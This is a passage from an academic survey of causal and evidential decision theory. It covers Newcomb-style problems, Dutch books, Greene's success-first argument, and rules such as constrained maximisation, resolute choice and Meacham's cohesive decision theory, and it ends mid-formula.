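The $7 gain also depends on Arntzenius's assumption that the follower of CDT has no credences about which bet she will make. If she instead expects to back the Yankees and hears that she will lose her bet, she can infer that the Yankees will probably lose, which makes the Red Sox the better bet by CDT's standard. Wells proves that she cannot both know that she follows CDT and expect to back the Yankees every time. Before the series, she would pay a small fee to silence the predictor, as a follower of EDT would.

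### Paying not to see a light

Wells designed *Newcomb Coin Toss* to avoid this problem. A fair coin determines whether a box contains a cheque for $6,000 or a bill for $4,000. The agent can take the box for free or pay $3,000 for it, which gains her nothing. A predictor, who has no influence on what is in the box, predicts whether she will pay and then sets a light:

- If the box contains the cheque and he expects her to take it for free, he turns the light on.
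- If it contains the bill and he expects her to pay, he turns the light off.
- Otherwise, he tosses another coin to decide.

She can look at the light before choosing or pay $2,000 not to see it. Suppose the predictor is infallible and she sees that the light is on. If she pays for the box, he expected this, so the box contains the cheque and she gains $3,000. If she takes it for free, he expected that, and the light is always on when the box contains a cheque but only half the time when it contains a bill. The chance of a cheque is then 2/3, so taking the box for free is worth 2/3 × $6,000 − 1/3 × $4,000, or about $2,667. The same reasoning gives the values when the light is off.

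| | Light on | Light off |
|---|---|---|
| Pay $3,000 for the box | $3,000 | −$3,667 |
| Take it for free | $2,667 | −$4,000 |

EDT recommends paying for the box in both cases. If a follower of EDT foresees this, looking is worth −$2,000 to her. Paying the fee and then taking the box for free is worth −$1,000, so she pays the fee. A follower of CDT looks at the light, takes the box for free and gains $1,000 on average.

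Whichever way the coin lands, the follower of EDT ends up $2,000 poorer than if she had looked and taken the box for free. Unequal opportunities can't explain her loss, since a fair coin determines what is in the box for everyone. Wells concludes that EDT is false.

### XOR Blackmail

*Functional Decision Theory* uses a similar case against EDT. A homeowner hears a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. An honest and highly accurate predictor finds out whether the rumour is true and predicts how she would respond to a letter asking for $1,000. He sends the letter only if exactly one of the following holds, and the letter explains this:

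- she has no termites and will pay;
- she has termites and will not pay.

In logic, "XOR" means "one or the other, but not both." Suppose that the predictor is never wrong and the letter arrives. If she pays, she has no termites and loses $1,000. If she refuses, she has termites and loses $1,000,000. EDT therefore recommends paying. CDT recommends refusing, because paying cannot affect whether the house has termites.

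Suppose the chance of termites is 1%. A homeowner who would refuse to pay expects to lose 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $10,000. One who would pay expects the same loss from termites, but she also gets the letter whenever her house has none, so she expects to lose another 0.99 × $1,000 = $990. Before any letter arrives, EDT therefore ranks refusing above paying, even though it recommends paying once the letter arrives. A homeowner who follows EDT would pay up to $990 in advance to block the letter, although she could ignore it for free.

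The case requires an honest predictor who knows how the homeowner will respond. It also requires that the homeowner still treat her response as evidence about the termites after reading the letter. A defender of EDT can point out that everyone who pays after receiving the letter has a sound house, while everyone who refuses has termites. This defence has the same limitation as it did in the baseball case. It explains why paying looks good once the letter arrives, but not why the homeowner would want to avoid receiving the letter.

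### A Dutch book against evidential Sleeping Beauties

Hitchcock's Dutch book against halfers in the Sleeping Beauty problem begins with a bet that costs 15 and pays 30 on tails. Beauty is then woken once on heads and twice on tails, and at each waking she can buy a bet that costs 10 and pays 20 on heads. If she accepts every bet, she loses 5 however the coin lands.

A halfer who follows CDT considers each bet fair. A halfer who follows EDT assumes that if she accepts the bet at one waking, she accepts it at the other. She expects to gain 10 from the later bets on heads and lose 20 on tails, so she refuses them.

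Conitzer (2015), in *A Dutch Book against Sleeping Beauties Who Are Evidential Decision Theorists*, constructed a Dutch book that works the other way. The researchers now wake Beauty on both Monday and Tuesday. One fair coin determines whether Monday's room is white or black. A second determines whether Tuesday's room is grey or the opposite of Monday's colour. On Tuesday she has forgotten Monday, and she can see only the colour of her present room. She receives the following offers:

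1. Before the experiment, she can pay 20 for a bet that returns 42 if Tuesday's room is grey.
2. Whenever she wakes in a white or black room, she can pay 24 for a bet that returns 33 if Tuesday's room has the opposite colour.

If she accepts every bet, she loses 2 whichever colour Tuesday's room is. The bets cost 44 and return 42 if the room is grey, and cost 68 and return 66 if it has the opposite colour.

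The first bet has an expected return of 21, so both theories recommend it. Suppose she then wakes in a white room. Three possibilities are equally likely: Monday's room is white and Tuesday's is grey, Monday's is white and Tuesday's is black, or Monday's is black and Tuesday's is white. Halfers and thirders disagree about the original problem, but they should agree on these probabilities. The chance that the rooms have opposite colours is 2/3, so on CDT the second bet has an expected return of 22 and she should refuse to pay 24 for it.

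Under EDT, accepting in the white room is evidence that she also accepts in the black one. If the colours are opposite, she then gains 9 twice. If Tuesday's room is grey, she loses 24. Accepting is therefore worth

2/3 × 18 − 1/3 × 24 = 4.

Refusing is worth nothing, so she accepts. She reasons the same way in a black room, which completes the Dutch book.

Conitzer attributes the mistake to a biased selection. Seeing a white room rules out the case where Monday's room is black and Tuesday's is grey, which is the only case in which accepting the bet in a black room loses money. In the white room, she therefore counts what she would gain by accepting in the black room but not what she might lose.

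The argument requires her choice in one room to be evidence about her choice in the other, although she has different information in each. An evidential decision theorist could deny that the choices are linked in this way and refuse the second bet. But the two situations are mirror images, so it is hard to see why she would accept in one and refuse in the other.

The defender might instead blame the memory loss, as defenders of CDT do when Beauty is the victim. But two people who share their money and reason alike could replace the two wakings, as long as neither knows which day is hers. They would make the same calculations and lose 2 between them without forgetting anything. The defender would then have to argue that a loss to the pair does not show that either person is irrational.

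### Lost control, new information, or neither

The two theories usually fail for different reasons, as the following table shows.

| Case | Theory that leads to the bad result | What changes before the later choice |
|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem, with the strategy ranked before the prediction | CDT | The agent can no longer influence the prediction |
| Transparent boxes | CDT and EDT | For CDT, the same loss of influence; for EDT, she sees the contents |
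| Yankees and Red Sox | EDT | She hears whether she will win |
| *Newcomb Coin Toss* | EDT | She sees the light |
| XOR Blackmail | EDT | She receives the letter |
| Conitzer's Sleeping Beauty | EDT | She sees the room's colour and may have forgotten a waking |
| Adversarial Offer with Opt-Out | CDT | Neither her influence nor her information |
| Satan's Apple | CDT and EDT | Nothing that explains the result |

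A follower of CDT pays in the Opt-Out case, and neither lost influence nor new information explains why. A buyer who follows EDT would keep his money because, if he learns nothing overnight, he would judge the purchase to be just as bad on Tuesday as he did on Monday.

*Dutch-Booking CDT*, an online post about Demski's bets before and during a choice, claims that CDT and EDT are both dynamically inconsistent but that only CDT is open to this kind of Dutch book. But *Newcomb Coin Toss* shows that a follower of EDT can still suffer a sure loss if she receives information between her choices.

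### Agents who can bind themselves

Binding oneself in advance removes more of EDT's bad results than of CDT's. Meacham points out that a follower of EDT who can bind herself will commit to one-boxing before she sees the transparent boxes, and to backing the Yankees before she hears any announcements, and so does as well as anyone. But even if she can bind herself, a follower of CDT takes both boxes if the predictor made the prediction before she was born. So among agents who can bind themselves, the argument from riches still counts against CDT but no longer against EDT.

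This difference arises because, under CDT, committing to one-box is useful only while it can influence the prediction, whereas under EDT it is also useful as evidence about a prediction already made. The same applies to the Adversarial Offer. If the buyer can commit only after the seller has made her prediction, then for at least one of the boxes, CDT still assigns a commitment to buy it an expected value of $0.50 or more. A buyer who follows CDT therefore commits to a purchase that loses $0.25 on average, whereas one who follows EDT would commit to declining.

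One might object that a follower of EDT who was born knowing what is in the boxes would take both, and might end up poor even if she could bind herself. Meacham replies that the argument from riches is about people who take both boxes despite expecting one-boxers to do better. This agent never expects one-boxing to make her richer, because she has always known what the boxes contain.

Meacham's comparison favours EDT only if bad results do not count against a theory when binding would prevent them. He rejects that condition, so he regards EDT's failures as real defects too. Wells adds that followers of CDT cannot bind themselves in the ordinary version of *Newcomb Coin Toss* either, yet they do better than followers of EDT. The inability to bind oneself therefore cannot explain why followers of EDT do worse.

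### Whether these results favour EDT

Failures of self-endorsement do not favour EDT over CDT. If a theory is false whenever it ranks another strategy above its own in a fair test, then the transparent-box version of Newcomb's problem refutes EDT just as the standard version refutes CDT.

The two theories are less evenly matched on losses. EDT never recommends taking an expected loss like the one in the Adversarial Offer, but that loss is calculated by EDT's own method. Sure losses are a more neutral test, but followers of both theories pay to avoid their own later choices. EDT's remaining advantage is that its failures here all involve new information, except in the infinite case of Satan's Apple, whereas CDT recommends paying in the Opt-Out case when nothing relevant has changed.

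How much this advantage matters depends on whether new information excuses EDT's changes of advice. Arntzenius's principle implies that it does not when every possible piece of information would change the agent's preference in the same direction. Someone who accepts the principle will therefore count these cases against both theories. If the principle is rejected, the Opt-Out case can be a reason to prefer EDT, but a defender of EDT still has to accept paying $2,000 to avoid seeing a light.

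## The success-first case against causal decision theory

In some problems, people who follow CDT or EDT end up poorer than people who use another rule. Success-first decision theorists treat such results as the main evidence about which rule is correct. They judge a decision rule by how well its users fare, and an act by whether the best rules recommend it. Their case against CDT grew out of a taunt that David Lewis, a two-boxer, reports in *Why Ain'cha Rich?*. One-boxers ask two-boxers, "if you're so smart, why ain'cha rich?", because one-boxers have millions and two-boxers have thousands.

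### Whether the predictor rewards irrationality

Lewis answers that he never had a choice about whether to have a million. When he chose, the opaque box was already empty, and he could only decide whether to take the thousand. The predictor had reserved the million for irrational people. Gibbard and Harper had already concluded that irrational people will get rich if someone is good at predicting irrational behaviour and rewards it generously. Lewis prefers to say that the predictor "pre-rewards" irrationality, because the choice comes after the money and does not cause it.

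Lewis asked whether everyone could accept this moral, whatever rationality turns out to be, and concluded that one-boxers could consistently reject it. His case of the predictor who announces the reward shows that EDT never counts a choice as irrational if the agent expects it to bring a million. Lewis calls the result a standoff, since one-boxers can keep treating their wealth as a sign of good sense while two-boxers keep denying that it is.

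Greene objects more directly that the predictor in Newcomb's problem responds only to whether he expects the agent to take one box. A follower of EDT who takes one box gets the million, but so does someone who takes one box out of a superstition about transparent containers. Someone who takes both boxes for a foolish reason gets only the thousand. To reward irrationality as such, the predictor would have to respond to how people reason, which would make it a different problem.

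Greene reads Gibbard, Harper and Lewis as making only the weaker claim that the predictor rewards an irrational act. A two-boxer can consistently believe this, but two-boxers are still poorer. Greene thinks causal decision theorists should accept that, on their view, rational people end up worse off.

### What an experiment can vary

Greene proposes to settle which decision rule is best by treating decision theory as an experimental field. Just as a pharmaceutical researcher looks for treatments and tests how well they work, a decision theorist should look for rules and test how well they bring about whatever the agent values.

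His model is Schelling, the economist behind Parfit's robber case. Schelling also studied a game in which two people in separate rooms each say "heads" or "tails" and win a prize if their answers match. In standard game theory, the two ways of matching are equally good, so each player has to pick at random, and they win half the time. In practice, a large majority of people say "heads", so players win much more often. Schelling concluded that a rule that works this well is rational, even if nobody can derive it from axioms.

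Greene's method has three steps:

1. Describe the agent's beliefs about her situation in as much detail as the problem requires, including her beliefs about what causes what.
2. Construct a situation in which those beliefs are accurate, so that her credences match the real chances.
3. Vary one factor, hold fixed everything it does not influence, and compare the average results.

The results of the experiment follow from the description of the problem, so nobody has to run it. The second step is needed because rational choice depends on what people believe, while their winnings depend on what is true, so a sensible person with false beliefs can end up poor. Greene points out that anyone who says that one-boxers get richer has already taken this step. Nozick originally specified only that the agent has great confidence in the predictor, and her confidence implies nothing about how much money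 anyone makes.

The third step leaves open which factor to vary. Suppose first that we vary the act. The predictor has already prepared the boxes for 1,000 people, with the million included for half of them. An experimenter then decides at random who will take one box and who will take both. About half the people in each group find the million, so one-boxers average about $500,000 and two-boxers about $501,000. Two-boxing would still have a $1,000 advantage if the predictor had included the million for more or fewer people.

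Now suppose the factor is the decision rule. Before the predictor examines anyone, the experimenter gives half the people a rule that recommends one-boxing and the other half a rule that recommends two-boxing. If the predictor is right 99% of the time, the first group averages $990,000 and the second $11,000.

Both experiments measure what a factor causes, without treating a choice as evidence. Greene concludes that someone who cares only about causes can still favour one-boxing. He thinks one-boxers and two-boxers who care only about causes disagree about whether to vary acts or theories, not about how to define expected utility.

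A follower of EDT would run a third experiment, in which people choose for themselves and the experimenter records their winnings without controlling for the prediction. That experiment also favours one-boxing in the standard problem. But if both boxes are transparent, a follower of EDT compares people who have seen the same contents, and among them two-boxers always get $1,000 more. The experiment that varies the rule favours one-boxing in both versions, so Greene's argument counts against EDT as well as CDT.

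The method also gives results in cases where CDT's advice is unstable. In *Death in Damascus*, nearly everyone dies whatever rule they use, so Greene finds no reason to prefer one rule to another. If one of the cities is more pleasant, the best rule is to go there, since its followers have a better last day. If a merchant sells an unpredictable coin toss, the best rule is to buy it. Varying the act instead of the rule is less informative, because the agent's beliefs about where Death is waiting change as she deliberates, and a situation that matched them would have to change too.

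### The Smoking Lesion

Greene tests whether a method that favours one-boxing also gives bad medical advice. He uses the *Smoking Lesion*, the philosopher Andy Egan's version of the case in which smoking and cancer have a common cause. Susan is deciding whether to smoke. People who abstain usually do better than those who smoke, just as one-boxers usually do better than two-boxers.

With the figures used earlier for the gene, smoking is worth 1 and avoiding cancer 10, and smokers average −7 while non-smokers average −2. But these are the results of a survey, not an experiment. To find out what abstaining achieves, an experimenter would have to assign people to smoke or abstain without regard to whether they have the condition. If half of each group then gets cancer, smokers average

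0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−9) = −4,

and non-smokers average

0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × (−10) = −5.

The result is the same if the experimenter assigns decision rules instead of acts, because Susan's rule has no effect on whether she develops the condition. Greene therefore concludes that she should smoke. Most decision theorists agree, but many rely on the intuition that abstaining would be foolish. Greene argues instead that abstaining is irrational because it prevents the pleasure of smoking without preventing cancer. He adds that if her rule did affect the condition, she would face Newcomb's problem and not a medical case.

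The same test helps with an objection to the argument from riches. In *Bluecomb*, a case invented by Wells, the opaque box contains a million only if a reliable observer judged yesterday that the agent has blue eyes. Blue has blue eyes and always takes one box, while Green has green eyes and always takes both. Blue gets far richer, although he gives up $1,000 each time. It would be a mistake to attribute his wealth to good choices, because he is rich due to his eye color. Wells thinks the argument from riches makes the same mistake about Newcomb's problem, where one-boxers are rich because the predictor gives them better opportunities.

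Greene's method supports what Wells says about *Bluecomb*. If an experimenter assigns rules at random and half of each group has blue eyes, the one-boxers average $500,000 and the two-boxers $501,000. In Newcomb's problem the same procedure favours one-boxing by $979,000, because the rule someone follows affects what the predictor does. The comparison with *Bluecomb* therefore defeats an argument that relies only on one-boxers tending to be rich, but not Greene's.

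Wells makes the two cases look more alike by supposing that the predictor scans people's brains for a neural property that one-boxers tend to have. For Greene, the best rule would depend largely on where the property comes from. If people are born with it and it merely inclines them towards one-boxing, it is like eye colour, and the best rule is to take both boxes. If they acquire it by adopting a one-boxing rule, the best rule is to take only one. Wells would not accept that the property's origin matters, because an agent standing in front of the boxes cannot change her brain's past, and he holds that circumstances outside her control have no bearing on whether she chooses rationally.

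### Which problems count

Any decision rule will do badly if someone punishes people for using it, so Greene excludes such problems. He calls a problem *theory-extensional* if its rewards and punishments do not depend essentially on which decision theory the agent uses, and *theory-intensional* if they do. If a demon killed everyone who follows CDT, that would not be evidence against CDT, just as poisoning every patient who received a flu treatment would not show that the treatment is ineffective. Newcomb's problem is theory-extensional because the predictor fills the boxes based only on how many it expects people to take.

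The restriction matters because rewards for irrationality are easy to invent. In *Desirable Dispositions and Rational Actions*, Chappell imagines a demon who scans brains and tortures anyone more than minimally rational. One reader replied that such cases are irrelevant because the demon responds to how people think, not to what they would choose. A success-first theorist needs a rule that does well when others respond only to her choices.

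*Functional Decision Theory* defines a fair problem more narrowly, as one in which the outcome depends only on what the agent does, or would do, in the dilemma at hand. Schwarz, in *On Functional Decision Theory*, objects that the whole dispute is about what "depends" means. If it means causal dependence at the time of choice, a causal decision theorist can say that Newcomb's problem itself is unfair, because the outcome also depends on what is already in the box. If it means evidential dependence, EDT will often do better. He doubts that anyone can state a neutral standard of fairness by which one rule always does best.

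Greene leaves open whether any theory is best in every suitable problem, but he suspects that none is. *Newcomb's Revenge*, in which a demon rewards people who would take two boxes in the original problem, is a good reason for this suspicion. The demon does not care what theory anyone follows, so the case is theory-extensional, but one-boxers do much worse in it.

Weatherson (2024), in *Why Ain't Evidentialists Rich?*, describes a game in which followers of EDT are the poorer ones. Chooser sees a fair coin land and then says "Up" or "Down". A demon, who has accurately predicted her plan for both results, hears what she says and guesses how the coin landed. If he has learned nothing about the coin, he guesses at random. Her payoffs are as follows:

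| | Demon guesses heads | Demon guesses tails |
|---|---|---|
| Heads, she says "Up" | 40 | 400 |
| Heads, she says "Down" | 0 | 0 |
| Tails, she says "Up" | 40 | 28 |
| Tails, she says "Down" | 0 | 44 |

On heads, everyone says "Up". On tails, a follower of EDT says "Down", because the demon will probably have foreseen this and will guess tails, which gives her 44. If she said "Up" and he had foreseen that, he would guess at random, and she would average 34. But her plan lets the demon work out how the coin landed, so she gets 40 on heads and 44 on tails, an average of 42.

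Gallow has proposed a theory that keeps causal dominance but recommends "Up" in both cases. On tails, it compares how much each answer gains over the other when the demon has foreseen it. Here that is 12 units for "Up" and 4 for "Down". Since someone who always says "Up" reveals nothing, the demon guesses at random, and her average is

(40 + 400 + 40 + 28) ÷ 4 = 127.

EDT would do better if the prize of 400 were below 60, but this prize is available only on heads, where the two theories agree. Weatherson concludes that defenders of EDT cannot coherently appeal to riches, because they think an agent who has seen tails should ignore what she could have won on heads. He does not extend this conclusion to philosophers who reject that assumption. A success-first theorist can say that always answering "Up" is the best rule to have before the coin lands, and so the right one to follow afterwards.

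If Greene is right that no decision rule does best in every problem, the rational act is the one recommended by whichever rule does best in the problem at hand. Which act that is can depend on where the problem begins. Greene's comparison starts when the agent could first have adopted a decision rule and counts everything that follows from adopting it. If the predictor acted before she was born, no rule she adopts can affect the prediction, so the experiment does not test her rule, though Greene says it might test whatever produced her. His causal version of the argument therefore does not show that she should take one box in that case.

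### How self-endorsement and exploitability enter the case

The success-first case can be put as an argument with three premises:

1. A decision theory is a means to an agent's ends, so one should judge it by the results of using it.
2. In some fair problems, followers of CDT get worse results than followers of another rule.
3. An act is rational if and only if the best rule for the problem recommends it.

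If all three are true, CDT sometimes gives the wrong advice. Greene argues for this conclusion from average results alone. Meacham had earlier recommended a "cohesive" theory, and McClennen had asked for a theory on which rationality is an asset. Greene, however, thinks a success-first theory is justified only by its payoffs. On his view, a rule that left its followers poor, as Maximin can, would not be justified even if it endorsed itself.

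Writers associated with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the safety of advanced artificial intelligence, add that CDT does not endorse itself. Two of them, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, wrote *Functional Decision Theory*. They also complain that a follower of CDT must modify or bind herself to do well, which takes foresight and sometimes money. In a passage that Greene quotes, they call relying on such commitments "inelegant, expensive, and impractical". An agent already disposed to act as she would have committed to act avoids the expense and does well even against a predictor she never expected. MIRI's writers often have in mind a program that can rewrite its own code, but people also have to anticipate a predictor before they can prepare for one.

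Self-endorsement supports the argument's first premise. On Monday, before the predictor examines her, a follower of CDT calculates the same two averages as Greene and agrees with the critic about which rule it would be better to have. This counts against an objection she might raise, that judging rules by their results applies a standard from outside her theory.

This support has limits. CDT compares the rules from the present moment, so by Wednesday she no longer ranks the one-boxing rule higher. If she had never suspected that predictors existed, she would have had no reason under CDT to change her rule on Monday either, even though a one-boxing rule would still have earned her the million.

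Oesterheld and Conitzer add voluntary losses, which support the second premise because a buyer who loses money on the Adversarial Offer cannot blame the predictor as easily as a two-boxer can. The buyer had good reason to expect a loss and could have declined, so a critic can say that buying the box was itself a mistake without claiming that the best rule makes the acts it recommends rational.

### From the best rule to the rational act

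Defenders of CDT concentrate on the third premise. They can accept that a one-boxing rule is the best rule to have when the predictor examines the agent, but still deny that she should take one box on Wednesday. Parfit held that it can be rational to acquire a disposition that leads to irrational acts.

Success-first theorists find it strange to separate rationality from success. Greene asks us to imagine people with the same goals, abilities, beliefs and luck. If some of them still regularly do better than others, it is natural to think they are more rational. False beliefs and bad luck can stop people from getting what they want, but it would be odd if rationality could too.

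*Desirable Dispositions and Rational Actions* quotes a different defence of the premise from Yudkowsky, who holds that a rational person never ends up envying someone else's "mere choices". Rachel, who takes both boxes, envies Irene, who takes one. But Rachel was free to take one box too, so it seems she could have had what she envies just by choosing it.

Chappell replies in the same post that Rachel does not envy Irene's choice. Rachel wishes that she had been *disposed* to take one box, so that the predictor would have given her the million, and that she had then surprised everyone by taking both. A success-first theorist will answer that this combination is nearly impossible if the predictor is good, because one can hardly have the disposition without making the choice. But this does not yet explain why someone who has only the choice left to make should want to leave $1,000 behind.

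Chappell also adapts Parfit's case of the man who made himself ignore threats and died when someone threatened him by mistake. In Chappell's version, Tom threatens to blow himself and Joe up unless Joe shines Tom's shoes. Excluding theory-intensional problems does not rule out this case, because Tom normally responds only to what Joe will do.

Suppose Joe loses 1 unit of utility by shining Tom's shoes and 500 by dying. If Joe is disposed to comply, Tom threatens him every day, and he loses 1 unit a day. If Joe is disposed to ignore threats, Tom threatens him by mistake once in 1,000 days, so Joe's expected loss is about half a unit a day. Ignoring threats is the better rule, so by the third premise Joe should refuse to shine the shoes even on the day when refusing will kill him. But if Tom made this mistake once in 100 days, Joe's expected loss would be about 5 units a day, and complying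 would be the better rule. So what Joe ought to do now would depend on how often Tom makes mistakes, even though Joe already knows that Tom has made one.

A success-first theorist can accept this result and compare Joe to someone who made a good bet and lost. But the comparison is weaker than it looks, because Joe can still pick up a brush, while a gambler cannot take back a lost stake.

Schwarz thinks the claim that another rule makes people more successful also depends on how one measures success. Suppose that both of Newcomb's boxes are transparent, that the predictor is right 99% of the time, and that everyone sticks to their rule whatever they see. The average winnings are then:

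| People compared | One-boxing rule | Two-boxing rule |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | $990,000 | $11,000 |
| People who see the million | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 |
| People who see an empty box | $0 | $1,000 |

Two-boxers always do better than one-boxers who see the same thing, and one-boxers do better overall only because more of them see the million. Schwarz accepts that both comparisons make sense. An engineer can use the one in the first row to decide what kind of agent to build if she wants it to earn as much as possible over its lifetime. Schwarz thinks the other two rows are closer to what should matter in a theory of choice, though he does not claim he can prove it.

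He adds that an engineer does not need a new decision theory to build successful agents, because she can give them different values. Suppose that a woman and her clone will each get five years in prison if both confess and one year if both stay silent. If only one confesses, that one goes free and the other gets ten years. A selfish follower of CDT confesses, since this shortens her own sentence whatever her clone does. But if she cares about her clone's sentence as much as her own, she wants to minimise the total, which is 2 years if both stay silent and 10 years otherwise. CDT then permits silence, and recommends it unless she is sure that her clone will confess. Similarly, someone proud enough to prefer ruin to giving in will refuse to pay a blackmailer, and blackmailers who know this will leave her alone.

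Schwarz suggests that evolution may have produced cooperative people in this way. If so, the fact that people who cooperate or resist threats often do well does not show that CDT is false. A success-first theorist will reply that comparing decision theories means holding goals fixed, and that an agent with different values has different goals. This reply is fair when the question is how to pursue selfish goals. Schwarz also admits that his caring agent would still take both of Newcomb's boxes, but he thinks such situations hardly ever arise.

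### Whether varying the theory assumes the conclusion

A causal decision theorist may complain that Greene gets his result by choosing to vary theories rather than acts. Imagine a hospital that gives its best rooms to patients who, its staff predict, will take a bitter and useless pill. A trial that made some people disposed to take the pill before they arrived would show that they recovered faster, because they got better rooms. A trial that handed out the pill after the rooms were allocated would show that it tasted bad and did not speed recovery. Both trials would be sound, but the first would be relevant to parents deciding how to raise a child near the hospital, and the second to a patient already in her room.

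Newcomb's agent is like the patient in her room, so Greene needs a reason for judging the agent's choice by the first kind of trial. He gives two. He finds it odd to treat rationality as a hindrance, and he argues that varying the theory an agent follows would unify the subject. Research on people with little time to think has to compare procedures, because an act has the same results however someone arrives at it. If ideal decision theory also compared procedures, both fields could use one method. But a causal decision theorist can agree that procedures deserve study without agreeing that the best procedure determines which acts are rational.

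In his earlier dissertation, Greene gives another reason, based on how science uses concepts. If rational rules are those that reliably lead to success given an agent's beliefs, then rationality helps to explain why some people do better than others. We could also predict that, given enough time and enough variety in their surroundings, people will tend to adopt such rules, because those who follow other rules keep getting bad results. But this prediction could be right even if CDT is the correct theory of rational choice. People would still drift towards one-boxing in a world full of predictors, and a two-boxer would say that they were becoming less rational even though they were more successful.

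Defenders of EDT face a similar complaint when they argue that one-boxing is rational because it has the higher expected return. Wells objects that an option's expected return is just its evidential expected value, so the argument assumes EDT. Greene's comparison is causal, so his argument does not assume EDT, but it does assume that we should assess the rule rather than the act. *Richness and rationality*, a 2018 paper by the philosopher Adam Bales, argues that the appeal to riches ends in deadlock, and that a more recent version of the argument by Caspar Hare and Brian Hedden does not break the deadlock.

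Causal decision theorists who want to keep some link between rational choice and wealth need a different way to compare one-boxers with two-boxers. Gallow looks for one in *Riches and Rationality*, using a dialogue between Erica, a one-boxer, and Chloe, a two-boxer. Chloe objects that Erica had more money in front of her, and suggests that a fair comparison would give them both the same boxes. On that comparison, Chloe averages $1,000 more than Erica. If the predictor is right 90% of the time, two-boxers find the million in one case out of ten. With those boxes, Chloe averages $101,000 and Erica would average $100,000. With the boxes that one-boxers usually get, Erica averages $900,000 and Chloe would average $901,000.

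The proposal fails in a game with two doors, where a predictor who is right 80% of the time has left $100 behind whichever door he expects the player *not* to choose. People who choose the black door average $20, but they would have averaged $80 if they had chosen the white door with the money where it was. Likewise, people who choose the white door would have done better with the black one, so neither choice is rational by Chloe's standard. Gallow has her revise her theory so that it again connects rational choice with riches, but the sign of rationality is now how much wealth a person's choices create over the long run, not how much she ends up with. The Adversarial Offer has the same structure as this game, except that the player can also keep her money and walk away.

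## Decision rules designed to be worth adopting

Anyone who claims that another rule has better results than CDT has to state that rule exactly, because a rule that gets the agent the million in Newcomb's problem may give terrible advice elsewhere. Five proposals have the agent evaluate a plan, a policy or her whole way of deciding instead of a single act. To improve on CDT by success-first standards, a rule should tell the agent to take one box even if she learns about the predictor only when she sees the boxes. It should also let Susan smoke in the *Smoking Lesion*, and it should tell the agent to decline the boxes in the Adversarial Offer and to refuse both offers in the version with an opt-out.

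### Constrained maximisation

In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), David Gauthier held that a disposition to choose is rational if and only if a person who has it can expect at least as much utility as he would with any other. Greene restates the rule in terms of plans, because the version about dispositions has further problems. In Greene's version, if the plan with the highest expected utility at a time *t*₀ includes doing an act at a later time *t*₁, the agent should do that act at *t*₁.

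If plans are ranked by their effects, Susan smokes, because no plan changes whether she has the condition that causes cancer. But Gauthier does not say when *t*₀ is. If the predictor examines the agent on Tuesday, a one-boxing plan is worth $979,000 more than a two-boxing plan when judged on Monday, but $1,000 less when judged on Wednesday. The rule therefore recommends one box or two depending on when the agent judges the plans.

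The Adversarial Offer has the same gap. Before the seller makes her prediction, a plan to buy either box is worth −$0.25, so the buyer should decline. After the prediction, at least one box looks worth $0.50 more than its price. Oesterheld and Conitzer read Gauthier's theory as implying that the buyer should decline the boxes, which requires *t*₀ to be before the prediction.

In 1993 Gauthier added the restriction that an agent should carry out a plan only if doing so leaves her better off than if she had never committed herself to it. Greene points out that the restricted rule works for assurances but not for threats. Parfit's stranded driver would keep his promise to pay for the ride, because paying at home is better than spending the night in the desert. But suppose someone plans to refuse all blackmail and a blackmailer threatens her anyway. Refusing now leaves her worse off than if she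 had never made the plan, so under the restricted rule she would pay, and a blackmailer who can foresee this has no reason to leave her alone.

### Resolute choice

McClennen's rule, from 1990, requires the agent to make an actual decision, and she judges plans at the time she makes it. When a resolute agent sees which plan has the highest expected utility, she resolves to follow it. Later she does what the plan requires because she resolved to.

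This works for an agent who learns on Monday that a predictor will examine her on Tuesday. But in the usual version of Newcomb's problem, the agent first hears of the prediction when someone offers her the boxes. She has made no resolution, so she takes both boxes, as she would under CDT. Greene sees this as part of a pattern that Chrisoula Andreou described in 2008, in which a rule that requires real commitments sometimes does worse than one that depends only on what the agent *would* have committed herself to.

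A real resolution has an advantage in *Satan's Apple*, where no stopping point is best. If Eve has resolved to stop after 100 pieces, resolute choice requires her to stop there. Meacham acknowledges that his own rule permits her to stop there but does not require it.

Resolving on a plan too late can be expensive. Suppose the buyer learns about the Adversarial Offer and its opt-out on Monday, a day after the seller filled the boxes. Opting out costs $0.20, and refusing both offers costs nothing. But because he cannot affect what is in the boxes, he calculates from his present credences that a plan to buy the more promising one is worth at least $0.50. He therefore resolves to decline the opt-out and buy a box, which loses him $0.25 on average, more than the $0.20 he would have lost by opting out.

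### Cohesive decision theory

Meacham's rule needs neither a resolution nor a warning. It tells an agent to do what she would have bound herself to do at the outset, if she could have. Let *S* be a comprehensive strategy, *ic* her initial credences and *iu* her initial utilities. The *cohesive expected utility* of *S* is

CoEU(*S*) = Σ *ic*(*w* : *S*) × *iu*(*w*), summed over all worlds *w*.

In every decision problem, she should choose the act that a strategy with the highest cohesive expected utility assigns to it.

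The agent can still act on what she has learned, because a strategy can assign one act to someone who believes it is raining and another to someone who believes it is dry. Her evidence affects which part of the strategy applies to her, but not how strategies rank.

"Initial credences" could mean the first credences she ever had, but Meacham finds it arbitrary to give those so much authority. He prefers to understand them as something like her *ur-priors*, the credences she ought to have if she had no evidence at all. Since she may not be sure what these are, he gives a second formula, which averages over the possibilities and uses her current utilities *u*:

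CoEU₂(*S*) = Σᵢ *cr*(*ic*ᵢ) × Σⱼ *ic*ᵢ(*w*ⱼ : *S*) × *u*(*w*ⱼ).

Here *cr*(*ic*ᵢ) is her present credence that *ic*ᵢ is the right set of initial credences.

A common complaint about cohesive decision theory is that people should do what is reasonable by their current credences, not by credences they have outgrown. Meacham answers that this begs the question if "reasonable" means maximising ordinary expected utility. If it means following cohesive decision theory, an agent who follows the theory already does what is reasonable by her current credences. In his view, the reason to accept the theory has to be that it gives intuitively correct advice.

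Whether it does depends on how we read the colon in the formula, which can stand for evidential or causal supposition. On the evidential reading, the agent takes one box, even when she can see the million, and declines the Adversarial Offer. But she also abstains from smoking, because a strategy of abstaining is good news about her health. Greene therefore thinks a success-first theorist needs the causal reading, which lets her smoke but makes Newcomb's problem much harder.

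### The threshold of 0.001

A strategy can affect a prediction only if the agent adopts it beforehand. From the ur-priors, however, she has no idea what the date is. Let *s* be her prior credence that she is located before the prediction, and suppose the predictor is nearly perfect. If she is located before it, a one-boxing strategy gets her $1,000,000 instead of $1,000, a gain of $999,000. If she is located after it, the same strategy costs her $1,000. One-boxing is the better strategy when

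*s* × $999,000 > (1 − *s*) × $1,000,

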